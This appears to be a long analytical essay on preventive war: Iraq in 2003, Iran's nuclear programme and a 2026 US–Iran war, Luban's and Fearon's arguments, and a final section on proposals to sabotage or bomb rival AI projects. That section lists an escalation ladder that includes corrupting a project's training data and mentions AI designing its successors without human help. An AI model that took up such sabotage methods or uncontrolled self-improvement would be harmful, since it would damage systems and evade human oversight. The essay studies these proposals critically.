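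Iran took a middle course, stopping short of a weapon while shortening the time it would need to make one. American intelligence agencies said in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had stopped work on designing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003. Fear of invasion may have been a reason, since American armies were in two neighbouring countries. But the agencies themselves pointed to the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear sites and the pressure that followed, which could have happened without a war. Iran also kept developing uranium enrichment technology, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

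### The strikes of June 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment and accept close inspection. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, arguing that the deal's limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles. Iran then gradually broke the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of this material, if enriched further, is enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten.

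In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. When a reporter reminded Trump of her assessment in June, he said he did not care what she said and that Iran had been very close to having one.

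Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American bombers struck three nuclear sites in support. A ceasefire began two days later. The fighting had killed roughly a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency suggested that they had set it back by only a few months, but the Pentagon soon raised the estimate to as much as two years.

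The timing of the bombing also prevented an inspection. On 12 June Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, and they have still not seen the plant. Inspectors in Iraq were disproving the case for war when it began in 2003, whereas those at Isfahan might have found something alarming, which would have given the attackers better evidence.

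### The war of 2026 and its changing aims

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time killing Khamenei and many senior officials. Shortly beforehand, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that Iran was "not enriching right now" but was trying to reach the point where it could. Brian Finucane, a former government lawyer who helped draft American letters to the Security Council, quotes Rubio in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) and reports that members of Congress who received intelligence briefings saw no evidence of an imminent threat. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

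Trump had also warned that Iran was developing missiles that could reach the United States. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Iran could have such a missile by 2035 if it decided to build one. Before the 2003 war, U.S. intelligence agencies had wrongly told the government that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The government went to war with Iran in 2026 with little support from the intelligence, which suggests that better intelligence would not always prevent such wars.

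The American government's public aims in the war, codenamed Operation Epic Fury, kept changing. The law professor Michael Schmitt traces them in Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Trump first urged Iranians to take over their government. Within days Vice President JD Vance called regime change "incidental" to stopping an Iranian bomb, while Rubio talked about Iran's missiles and navy. The White House settled on four aims: destroying Iran's missiles, destroying its navy, cutting off its allied militias and making sure it never had a nuclear weapon. It later added reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil that had been open until the war began.

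Schmitt objects that these aims needed different wars. Aircraft could sink a navy, but replacing a government would have required ground forces and a plan for what came next. The changes in aim also make the war harder to justify as prevention, because nobody can check whether force was necessary without knowing which threat it was meant to avert. Air defences might have dealt with the missiles Rubio cited, and inspectors with the uranium.

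Finucane also thinks diplomacy had not been exhausted. Omani officials, who were mediating between the two governments, said just before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. He reports that the timing of the attack depended on a chance to kill Khamenei.

### An old war or a new one?

The United States gave its legal reasons in a letter to the Security Council on 10 March. It claimed that the attacks were "necessary and proportionate actions" in self-defence and in defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). It also referred to an existing "international armed conflict" with Iran, and argued that any judgement of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian misconduct.

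Six weeks later the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, dropped imminence altogether. His memorandum, the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". His argument has four steps:

1. Iran and the militias it arms had been attacking Americans and Israelis for years. There were well over 100 attacks on American personnel in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and Iran fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April and October 2024.
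2. These attacks started an armed conflict, which was already under way when the United States joined the fighting in June 2025.
3. The ceasefire that month was only a pause. An armed conflict ends when military operations have stopped with some permanence, and both sides were still preparing to fight.
4. The February attack therefore resumed an old war. A state in an ongoing conflict does not have to show before each operation that an attack is imminent, or that force is again necessary and proportionate. If it did, Rubinstein says, the operation would pass.

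This argument has some merit. Iran did attack Israel directly, and a government that supplies militias can keep each attack small enough to avoid a large response. If lawyers judge every rocket separately, the victim may never have a right to do anything that would stop the attacks. The eight months of rearming after the twelve-day war were also a poor peace. The government has some support outside its own legal offices, from Thomas Oakley, a US Army lawyer who argued for preventive self-defence soon after the war began.

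The critics are more numerous. More than 100 international law experts signed a letter saying that the strikes violated the UN Charter, according to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* collection. Finucane answered Rubinstein in detail in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026). He points out that Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that in October the State Department listed it among eight wars Trump had ended.

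His main objection is that Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. The first determines when an armed conflict exists, and therefore when the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians. Lawyers deliberately set that threshold very low, and the capture of a single soldier can be enough. The second governs when a state may resort to force. If any armed conflict removed the need to satisfy the rules on resorting to force, one captured soldier could make a full-scale invasion lawful. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but hardly anyone thinks this made Russia's 2022 invasion legal.

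Finucane also disputes the history, noting that Iran's 2024 barrages followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials in Damascus. Rubinstein gives no precise start date for either conflict, so it is difficult to tell who attacked first. He also identifies no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States after June 2025. He argues that necessity and proportionality need not be reassessed, but the only authority he cites is a speech about armed groups in which an earlier legal adviser said this only of imminence.

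I find the critics more persuasive on the law. If a ceasefire leaves both sides free to resume fighting without showing that they need to, then Iran could lawfully have attacked during those eight months, since its government also says it was defending itself. As in 2003, officials told the public that waiting was too dangerous but based most of their legal argument on an earlier war.

Rubinstein makes the preventive argument in a footnote, where he writes that the "last effective opportunity" to defend a population from an Iranian nuclear attack would be before Iran had a nuclear weapon and the means to deliver it. This is the strongest moral argument for the war, and it does not depend on whether an older conflict was still going on. It would also have justified the raid on Osirak. Finucane notes that the American government rejected that reasoning in 1981, saying that a state's capacity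 to destroy its neighbour was not a sufficient reason to use force.

### Iran at the end of 2026

The American military badly damaged Iran's navy, missile forces and nuclear plants. But Khamenei's son Mojtaba quickly succeeded him, and Iran attacked its neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, causing a global fuel crisis. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum signed in June both failed, and fighting resumed on 8 July. Schmitt (2026) wrote in *The Iran War* on 20 November that the United States was losing the war despite having won nearly every engagement.

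Estimates of the number of people killed in Iran range from about 3,400 (the UN's humanitarian office) to 7,650 (the human rights group Hengaw). Including Lebanon and the other countries involved, estimates of the total range from 9,000 to 15,000. American missiles hit a school and killed around 170 people, most of them children. By November, the Pentagon estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion.

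In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was claiming attacks on ships in the strait. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026). A few days later, the headline of CBS News' *Live Updates* reported him saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

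The state of Iran's nuclear programme is largely unknown. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA told its members in November that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency's latest figure for the uranium stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)), and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 18 November that Iran was making the inspectors' return part of a wider deal (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)).

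Iran has no known bomb, and the strikes have deprived it of most of the plants it would use to enrich more uranium. That is a real achievement, and it may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years. But ten bombs' worth of uranium is unaccounted for, and the government that controls it has seen its leader killed while the country had no nuclear deterrent. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that strikes could push a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Iran's programme has probably gone underground to some extent, but outsiders have not been falsely reassured, since the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding inspections in November.

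### How would anyone know that a strike had worked?

When no attack follows a preventive strike, the strike may have prevented one, or the country may never have been going to attack. Supporters of a successful strike can therefore never show the attack it prevented, which would be their best evidence, while supporters of an unnecessary strike can claim that it worked.

The absence of an attack after a strike proves little about whether the strike was needed. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that a country would otherwise have attacked within ten years, and that the strike was certain to prevent it. Ten years would then pass without an attack whether or not the threat was real, so the chance that it was real is still 10 per cent. Now suppose that the strike had only a 50 per cent chance of preventing a real attack. There was then a 5 per cent chance of a real threat that the strike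 stopped, and a 90 per cent chance that there was no threat. After ten years without an attack, the chance that the threat was real falls to 5 in 95, or about 5.3 per cent, which makes the quiet weak evidence that the strike was unnecessary.

After an invasion, searchers can read the government's files and question its officials, which is how the world learned that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Bombing does not provide that access, and it may end the inspections that did. Iraqi sources answered many of the questions about Osirak, but only after three decades and the fall of the government.

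A government could also say beforehand what it expects a strike to achieve, in terms others can check. For Iran, these might include how long it would take to make a bomb, a full account of the uranium, and inspectors at the remaining sites. The 2015 agreement did fairly well on these measures while it lasted, with far fewer deaths. The June 2025 strikes destroyed more equipment than the agreement removed, but they left the uranium unaccounted for, and eight months later the same government said it had to attack again.

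## What a general right of preventive war would do to other states

In January 2026 Iran's government could have made much the same case for preventive war that the American government made a month later. Two hostile and better-armed powers had bombed Iran the previous June and were preparing to fight again. A general right of preventive war would belong to Iran as much as to the United States. The High-level Panel objected in 2004 that "allowing one to so act is to allow all", and David Luban developed that objection in detail the same year.

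### Luban's case against a general permission

In *Preventive War* (2004), Luban judges a rule about war by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He says "most" because if every state always obeyed, the best rule would probably be never to fight. The rule he tests would let a state go to war over an emerging threat whenever fighting now would be better than waiting until an attack was imminent.

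This rule would allow a great many wars. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state who was not averse to using force, warned in August 2002 against making prevention a principle that every nation could use. Luban points out that the rule would entitle rivals such as India and Pakistan, North Korea and Japan, or Ethiopia and Eritrea to attack each other. He adds that it would have justified a first strike by either superpower during the Cold War if that side had seen a good opportunity. These examples somewhat overstate his case because, as he concedes in a footnote, many of these wars could still be unnecessary or disproportionate. But the government that wanted to attack would itself decide whether its war was proportionate.

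A general right of preventive war could also expose a state to attack for buying weapons, joining an alliance or moving troops, which governments do all the time. Under an imminence rule, a state becomes a target only when it is preparing to attack someone.

Luban also argues that reasonable people disagree about distant risks even when they have the same evidence, and that people making decisions about war are often less reasonable than usual. The threatening state's leaders may not know themselves what they will do in five years. A general right of preventive war would therefore apply in the cases where governments are most likely to be wrong.

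Luban's third objection is that the permission would create some of the threats it allows states to attack. Suppose India is permitted to strike whenever it judges that Pakistan will become dangerous. Pakistan cannot predict that judgement, so it has to treat India as a possible attacker, which gives Pakistan grounds to strike first under the same rule. India knows this, so it has a reason to strike sooner. Luban borrows the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how a person may have to shoot his rival in self-defence to stop the rival from shooting him in self-defence, even if neither wants a fight.

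Governments could also invoke a right of preventive war dishonestly, and Luban thinks the American government did so over Iraq. He gives this objection less weight because his first three apply even when everyone is sincere.

Someone who favours preventive war can ask how many wars is too many, since the permission might reduce the killing if each preventive war replaces a larger one later. Luban answers that nobody can test this by experiment, so we have only history to go on. States have mostly gone to war when they thought it was in their interest, which he considers close to what the permission would allow, and in the twentieth century those wars devastated Europe. This is weak evidence, because many of them were plain conquest, which no doctrine of prevention would excuse. The argument about India and Pakistan is better, since it depends only on what the rule would permit them to do.

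### The exception for rogue states

Supporters of preventive war often cite the 1930s, when Britain and France might have stopped Hitler easily by attacking before Germany had rearmed. Luban accepts the example and uses it to justify an exception for preventive war against a "rogue state", which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can be imminent if it is very likely, say 80 per cent, even if it is not close in time.

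He limits the exception in several ways:

- Only the state under threat may act. Luban thought that Iraq under Saddam Hussein was plainly a rogue state, but that any new Iraqi weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel. Those countries might have had a right to attack Iraq, but the United States and Britain did not.
- The danger must be to people's lives and basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor, because it depended on imported raw materials and the American navy could cut them off.
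- The danger must come from what the other state intends. Otherwise a country that emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas could become a legitimate target.
- A government may not add up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80 per cent after a little more than fifteen years. But a rival that is 90 per cent likely not to attack in any given year probably has no plan to attack.

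The exception also covers governments likely to give WMD to terrorists. Luban is wary of extending it to governments that merely fail to suppress terrorists, since that would have entitled the United States to conquer Russia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

With these limits, the exception allows far fewer wars than the general permission, and it relies more on a state's public record than on forecasts. Two of Luban's objections still apply. Deciding which states are rogues takes judgement, and this was hard even in the 1930s. Luban notes that as late as 1937 Winston Churchill wrote that Hitler might turn out to be one of the great figures who enrich history. The opposite mistake happened in 2003. Iraq had the first three features of a rogue state, but intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that it also had the fourth. The exception might therefore have allowed Iran or Israel to invade Iraq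 over weapons that did not exist.

Mutual fear also remains a problem. A government that learns its enemies consider it a rogue has a new reason to arm or to strike first. It can usually call those enemies rogues too, as Iran's leaders could.

The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes defended a similar exception in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005). They modelled the decision to use force against rogue states and concluded that a wider right of self-defence may be proper under certain conditions. Luban did not rule out in principle giving the wider right only to the United States, as a kind of sheriff, but he thought nobody had yet made a good enough case for it.

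Luban's exception works best against a state as openly aggressive as Nazi Germany, whose rearmament was not in doubt. In less obvious cases, someone other than the attacker needs to judge whether it applies. Buchanan and Keohane meant their scheme to provide such a judge.

### Why a declining state fights

Luban's argument assumes that governments would use the permission if they had it. They might not, because war is destructive and two states that foresee the damage should both prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that preventive wars happen despite this because a rising power cannot bind itself not to use its greater strength later. He calls this a commitment problem.

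Suppose two states are competing for a prize, such as control of a region, worth 1 now and 1 in a later period. One is stronger today but declining. If it fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning the prize for both periods, and the war does it damage worth 0.2. Fighting is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

If the declining state waits, its rival can offer it the whole prize for now, which is worth 1. Later, the rival will be strong enough to take 0.8 of the prize, leaving the declining state 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, less than it expects from fighting, so it fights.

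Both states would prefer a deal in which the declining state kept 0.75 of the prize in each period. The declining state would get 1.5 in total, which is better than war. The rival would get 0.5, while a war now would give it a 0.2 chance of the prize in each period, worth 0.4 in total, minus its own losses from fighting. But the rival can't make a believable promise to keep the deal. Once it is stronger, it will do better by taking 0.8 than by settling for 0.25, and no court or police force can hold it to its word.

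Whether the states fight depends on how far power will shift. If the declining state would have 0.5 later instead of 0.2, waiting would be worth 1.5, more than the 1.4 it could get by fighting, so it would keep the peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition that states fight when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace leaves for them to share. If the rival would also lose 0.2 in the war, it could secure only 0.2 by fighting now, against 0.8 by waiting, so the shift is 0.6. The surplus is the total prize of 2 minus what each side could get by fighting (1.4 and 0.2), or 0.4. The shift is larger, so they fight. If the rival would get only 0.5 later, the shift is 0.3, which is smaller than the surplus, so they stay at peace.

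Nobody in this example is mistaken or expects an invasion. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. He illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it could have used its control of oil to pressure Washington, though it would not have invaded the United States. This logic is hard to reconcile with self-defence, because a state may go to war to avoid losing influence rather than lives.

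Fearon also applies the idea to July 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid a preventive attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Disarmament under inspection could work the same way. But giving up a source of strength makes it harder to refuse the next demand. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more. The Soviet Union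 then attacked. North Korea gave similar reasons for keeping its weapons after 2003.

### Attacking a rival that is not arming

In the simplest version of this theory, everyone can see the shift in power coming, as they might if it came from economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government chooses to make and may be able to hide. If other states could see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter it and there would be peace. If they can't, a government may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

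Extending the earlier example shows how. Suppose the declining state will be left with 0.2 later if its rival is secretly building a weapon, and 0.5 if it is not. If the rival is arming with probability *q*, waiting is worth 1.5 − 0.3*q*. Fighting is still worth 1.4, so the declining state should attack if *q* is above one in three. It would therefore attack at 40 per cent, even though the rival is probably not arming.

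A more frightening weapon makes this worse. If the weapon would later leave the declining state with nothing, that state should attack at any probability above 20 per cent.

Inspections can keep the peace, but only if they are likely enough to catch a real programme. Suppose *q* is 40 per cent. If inspectors would catch a real programme half the time and they find nothing, *q* falls to 25 per cent and the declining state waits. If they would catch one only a fifth of the time, finding nothing lowers *q* to about 35 per cent, and the declining state still attacks.

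The rival also chooses whether to arm. Suppose a secret programme costs it 0.1 and the declining state cannot tell whether the programme exists. The rival would always arm if the declining state never attacked, but the declining state would always attack a rival that always armed, which would make arming a waste of money. With these numbers, the only stable outcome is that the rival arms one time in three and the declining state attacks two times in three. Because the declining state attacks without knowing whether the rival is arming, two-thirds of its attacks hit a rival that is not arming.

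If the declining state's losses from attacking fell from 0.2 to 0.15, it would tolerate less risk. The rival would then arm only one time in six, and five-sixths of the attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also find in their own model that a more effective preventive war is more likely to hit a state that is not arming.

"Known Unknowns", by Debs and Monteiro, treats the 2003 invasion as a mistaken war that a rational government could still have chosen. An Iraqi nuclear weapon would have greatly shifted power in the Middle East, American leaders expected to win easily, and they did not know enough about Iraq to be sure that it had no nuclear programme. This account can explain the war without assuming that anyone in Washington lied or acted irrationally. It also explains why Iraq's denials did so little to reassure Washington, because a government that was secretly arming would have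 denied it too.

The model explains the American mood of 2002 better than the decision to attack in March 2003. By March, the inspectors had given Washington better information, which in the model should make an attack less likely. The explanation also depends on the prospect of Iraqi nuclear weapons, since chemical weapons would hardly have shifted power enough. American officials also badly underestimated the cost of the war. A government that puts the cost at 0.2 when it is really 0.6 will attack in cases where waiting would have been better even for that government.

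Other work suggests that uncertainty can also prevent wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on shocks to the balance of power, assumes that states use past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift, whereas models usually assume they already know. Commitment problems still cause wars under this assumption, but fewer than the older models predict. The two findings are compatible because a state that suspects a hidden weapon has more reason to fight now, even though doubt about its own decline would give it less.

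Even when an attack is rational in the model, the calculation includes only the gains and losses of the two governments. It leaves out the deaths of conscripts in a war started because *q* was 40 per cent.

### How few wars began preemptively

Luban's fear that two rivals would each rush to strike first is easier to check against history than most of his argument. Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars, counting those that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon, and found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six Day War. The Six Day War may not count if Kurtulus is right about 1967.

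Fearon's theory helps to explain why there are so few. He compares states to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. But this mistrust makes peace impossible only if the advantage of shooting first is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

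Suppose two states share a prize equally, and each would have a 60 per cent chance of winning it all by attacking first but only 40 per cent if the other attacked first. If each would suffer losses from war equal to 15 per cent of the prize, attacking is worth 45 per cent of it, less than the half they already have. War becomes tempting only if those losses fall below 10 per cent. Fearon finds no sign that European leaders thought war was unavoidable for this reason even in July 1914, when they believed strongly in striking first. They had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

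Reiter's count is therefore good evidence that fear of an imminent attack seldom starts a war by itself. It is less reassuring about the effects of a general right of preventive war, because Luban is worried about preventive attacks, which seem to be more common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That is probably too sweeping, but it suggests that states are more willing to fight because they expect their power to decline than because they expect to be attacked.

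The wars in Reiter's count also happened in a world where striking first usually had political disadvantages. Fearon notes that in 1914 these competed with the military advantages of going first until the end. A general permission to strike first would reduce the political disadvantages, so the danger may be greater than we would expect from Reiter's count. Even a few preemptive wars can do enormous harm, since one of Reiter's three was the First World War.

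### Would governments obey a ban anyway?

The choice of rule matters much less if powerful states do what they want regardless. Richard Betts, an American strategist, wrote for the Carnegie Council in March 2003 that he knew of no case in which international law had stopped a government from starting a war. In his view, governments decide on other grounds and use the law to justify the decision in public.

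Luban replies that states break every rule of just war, and that we should judge a moral rule by what it would achieve if states mostly followed it. That is a fair way to choose between ideals, but it doesn't answer Betts's point. If the ban restrains nobody, permitting preventive war would not cause the extra wars Luban fears.

A better reply is that the ban can make war less attractive even when it can't reliably prevent it. In the two-period example, fighting was worth 1.4 and waiting 1.2. If breaking the rule leads to lost allies, sanctions and trouble at home that reduce the value of fighting by 0.25, to 1.15, a purely self-interested government will wait. A government that would be left with nothing later will still attack, because waiting is then worth only 1. So a ban would mostly prevent wars in which attacking is only slightly better than waiting.

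Britain insisted on a legal basis for invading Iraq, and the United States paid a large share of the war's cost. Both facts suggest that such drawbacks are real, though they were too small to stop the invasion.

It is harder to establish whether the invasion encouraged other states to start preventive wars. The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War*, an opinion column that opposed such wars, conceded that the invasion had not yet led other states to feel free to do the same. Since then, Vladimir Putin has justified the 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly as defence against a growing threat, and he mentioned Iraq in the speech announcing it. He would very likely have invaded without the American example, but it gave him an easy answer to American objections and made it harder for Washington to persuade other governments that it was defending the rule against preventive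 war.

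## Proposals to use force early against dangerous AI, and the idea of an AI steward

Since 2025 several researchers have applied the argument for striking early to artificial intelligence. They fear the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and propose that governments sabotage or even bomb AI projects that come too close to it. Older proposals would instead have an AI watch for many kinds of catastrophe and stop them early. The difference matters because a government that attacks a rival's computers has equals who can retaliate, while a sufficiently powerful AI might have none.

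### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it could control the AI. If it kept control, it might learn to find every enemy submarine, or build a missile defence good enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable such a project before it gets that far, and they expect governments, knowing this, to hold back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

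They describe a ladder of measures that a worried government could climb:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting its training data so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, or widen the conflict.

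Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Most AI companies have poor security, and training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident. But sabotage that looks like an accident is not a clear warning. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

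They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of AI research in a year, and its rivals might never catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja call their approach preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Most of what they propose is preventive, because a country that is training an AI has not attacked anyone and may not intend to. They reply that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, so disrupting it is self-defence. They say Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, which is Fearon's commitment problem with much higher stakes.

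Hendrycks and colleagues cite two Cold War episodes as evidence that states think this way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The examples show that a rival's rise tempts governments to strike, but neither attack happened, and governments lived with a danger they had thought intolerable.

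### Would anyone see the danger point coming?

MAIM works only if governments know roughly how far their rivals have got. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) doubts that they can know this. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but counting them would not reveal a sudden advance from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, or in any of a dozen laboratories, and monitoring a rival's project looks much like stealing its secrets.

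Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. They would be misreading the chips as earlier analysts misread Iraq's aluminium tubes. He also fears that each side, knowing the other might strike on such evidence, would want to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks. But they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would make the race safer by adding inspections, agreed escalation ladders and talks about which activities are unacceptable. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could set earlier limits if that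 proved wrong. They also think the limits can stay somewhat vague, since nobody has tested which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

This answers only part of the objection. Rivals would misread one another even without MAIM, but a government that has prepared its attacks, announced that it is ready to use them and declared a rival's research an act of war is more likely to act on a mistake. The inspections would reduce that danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. But Iraq accepted inspectors under threat in 2002, and the United States invaded anyway.

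The comparison with Iran is also weaker now than when Hendrycks and Khoja published it in September 2025. At that time, the June strikes could still seem a limited success. Five months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and inspectors still cannot account for its uranium.

### A treaty that permits attacks

A treaty could instead set out the right to strike in advance. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Anyone with more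 than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against those who break the rules. Its main terms are these:

- **Trigger:** credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. This applies to countries that never signed, and Article XV extends it to those that withdraw.
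- **Means:** cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.
- **Last resort:** except in emergencies, measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first.
- **Limits:** the action must be necessary and proportionate. It may not serve as a pretext for regime change, annexation or wider military aims, and it must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone.
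- **Publicity:** the attacker must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
- **Review:** an Executive Council examines each action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against one that followed the rules.

These limits are better than anything the United States accepted in 2003. The publicity rule alone would have made it awkward to change the stated reason for the 2026 war with Iran between the first week and the second. The evidence might be better too, because large clusters of chips use a lot of power and are easier to find than a few tons of nerve agent. Scher and colleagues admit that research is harder to monitor, since a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

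The draft is weak on when force is allowed and who reviews it. "Imminently" refers to the start of a forbidden project, not to an attack, so the draft stretches the right of self-defence in Article 51 much as the Bush administration did. Because the field moves so fast, the exception for emergencies could also become the normal case. Scher and colleagues give a government accused of cheating only five days to explain itself, hoping that the others will wait that long. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, the countries most able to carry out the strikes it reviews.

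Scher and colleagues list the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 among their precedents. Iraq had already destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons by then, so the precedent also shows the risk of acting on poor evidence.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Experts disagree about whether any government would attack another over AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, at the sceptical end of the debate and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain the main reason for doubt, citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop the other from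 doing something that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the AI programme.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

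Good inspections would therefore protect harmless projects from mistaken attacks, but they might also give a rival the proof that persuades it to attack a dangerous one.

Patell and Guest break the fear behind such an attack into three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the ones before it are true. They would see a danger of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent. If American promises halved the last figure, the danger would fall to 5 per cent. If China would attack only when the danger was at least 8 per cent, those promises would prevent a war even though Chinese leaders still saw a 5 per cent danger.

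But such promises are hard to believe. Patell and Guest point out that penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer, and that a government's intentions may change once it has overwhelming power. They suggest looking for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival, though some of the technology needed does not exist yet.

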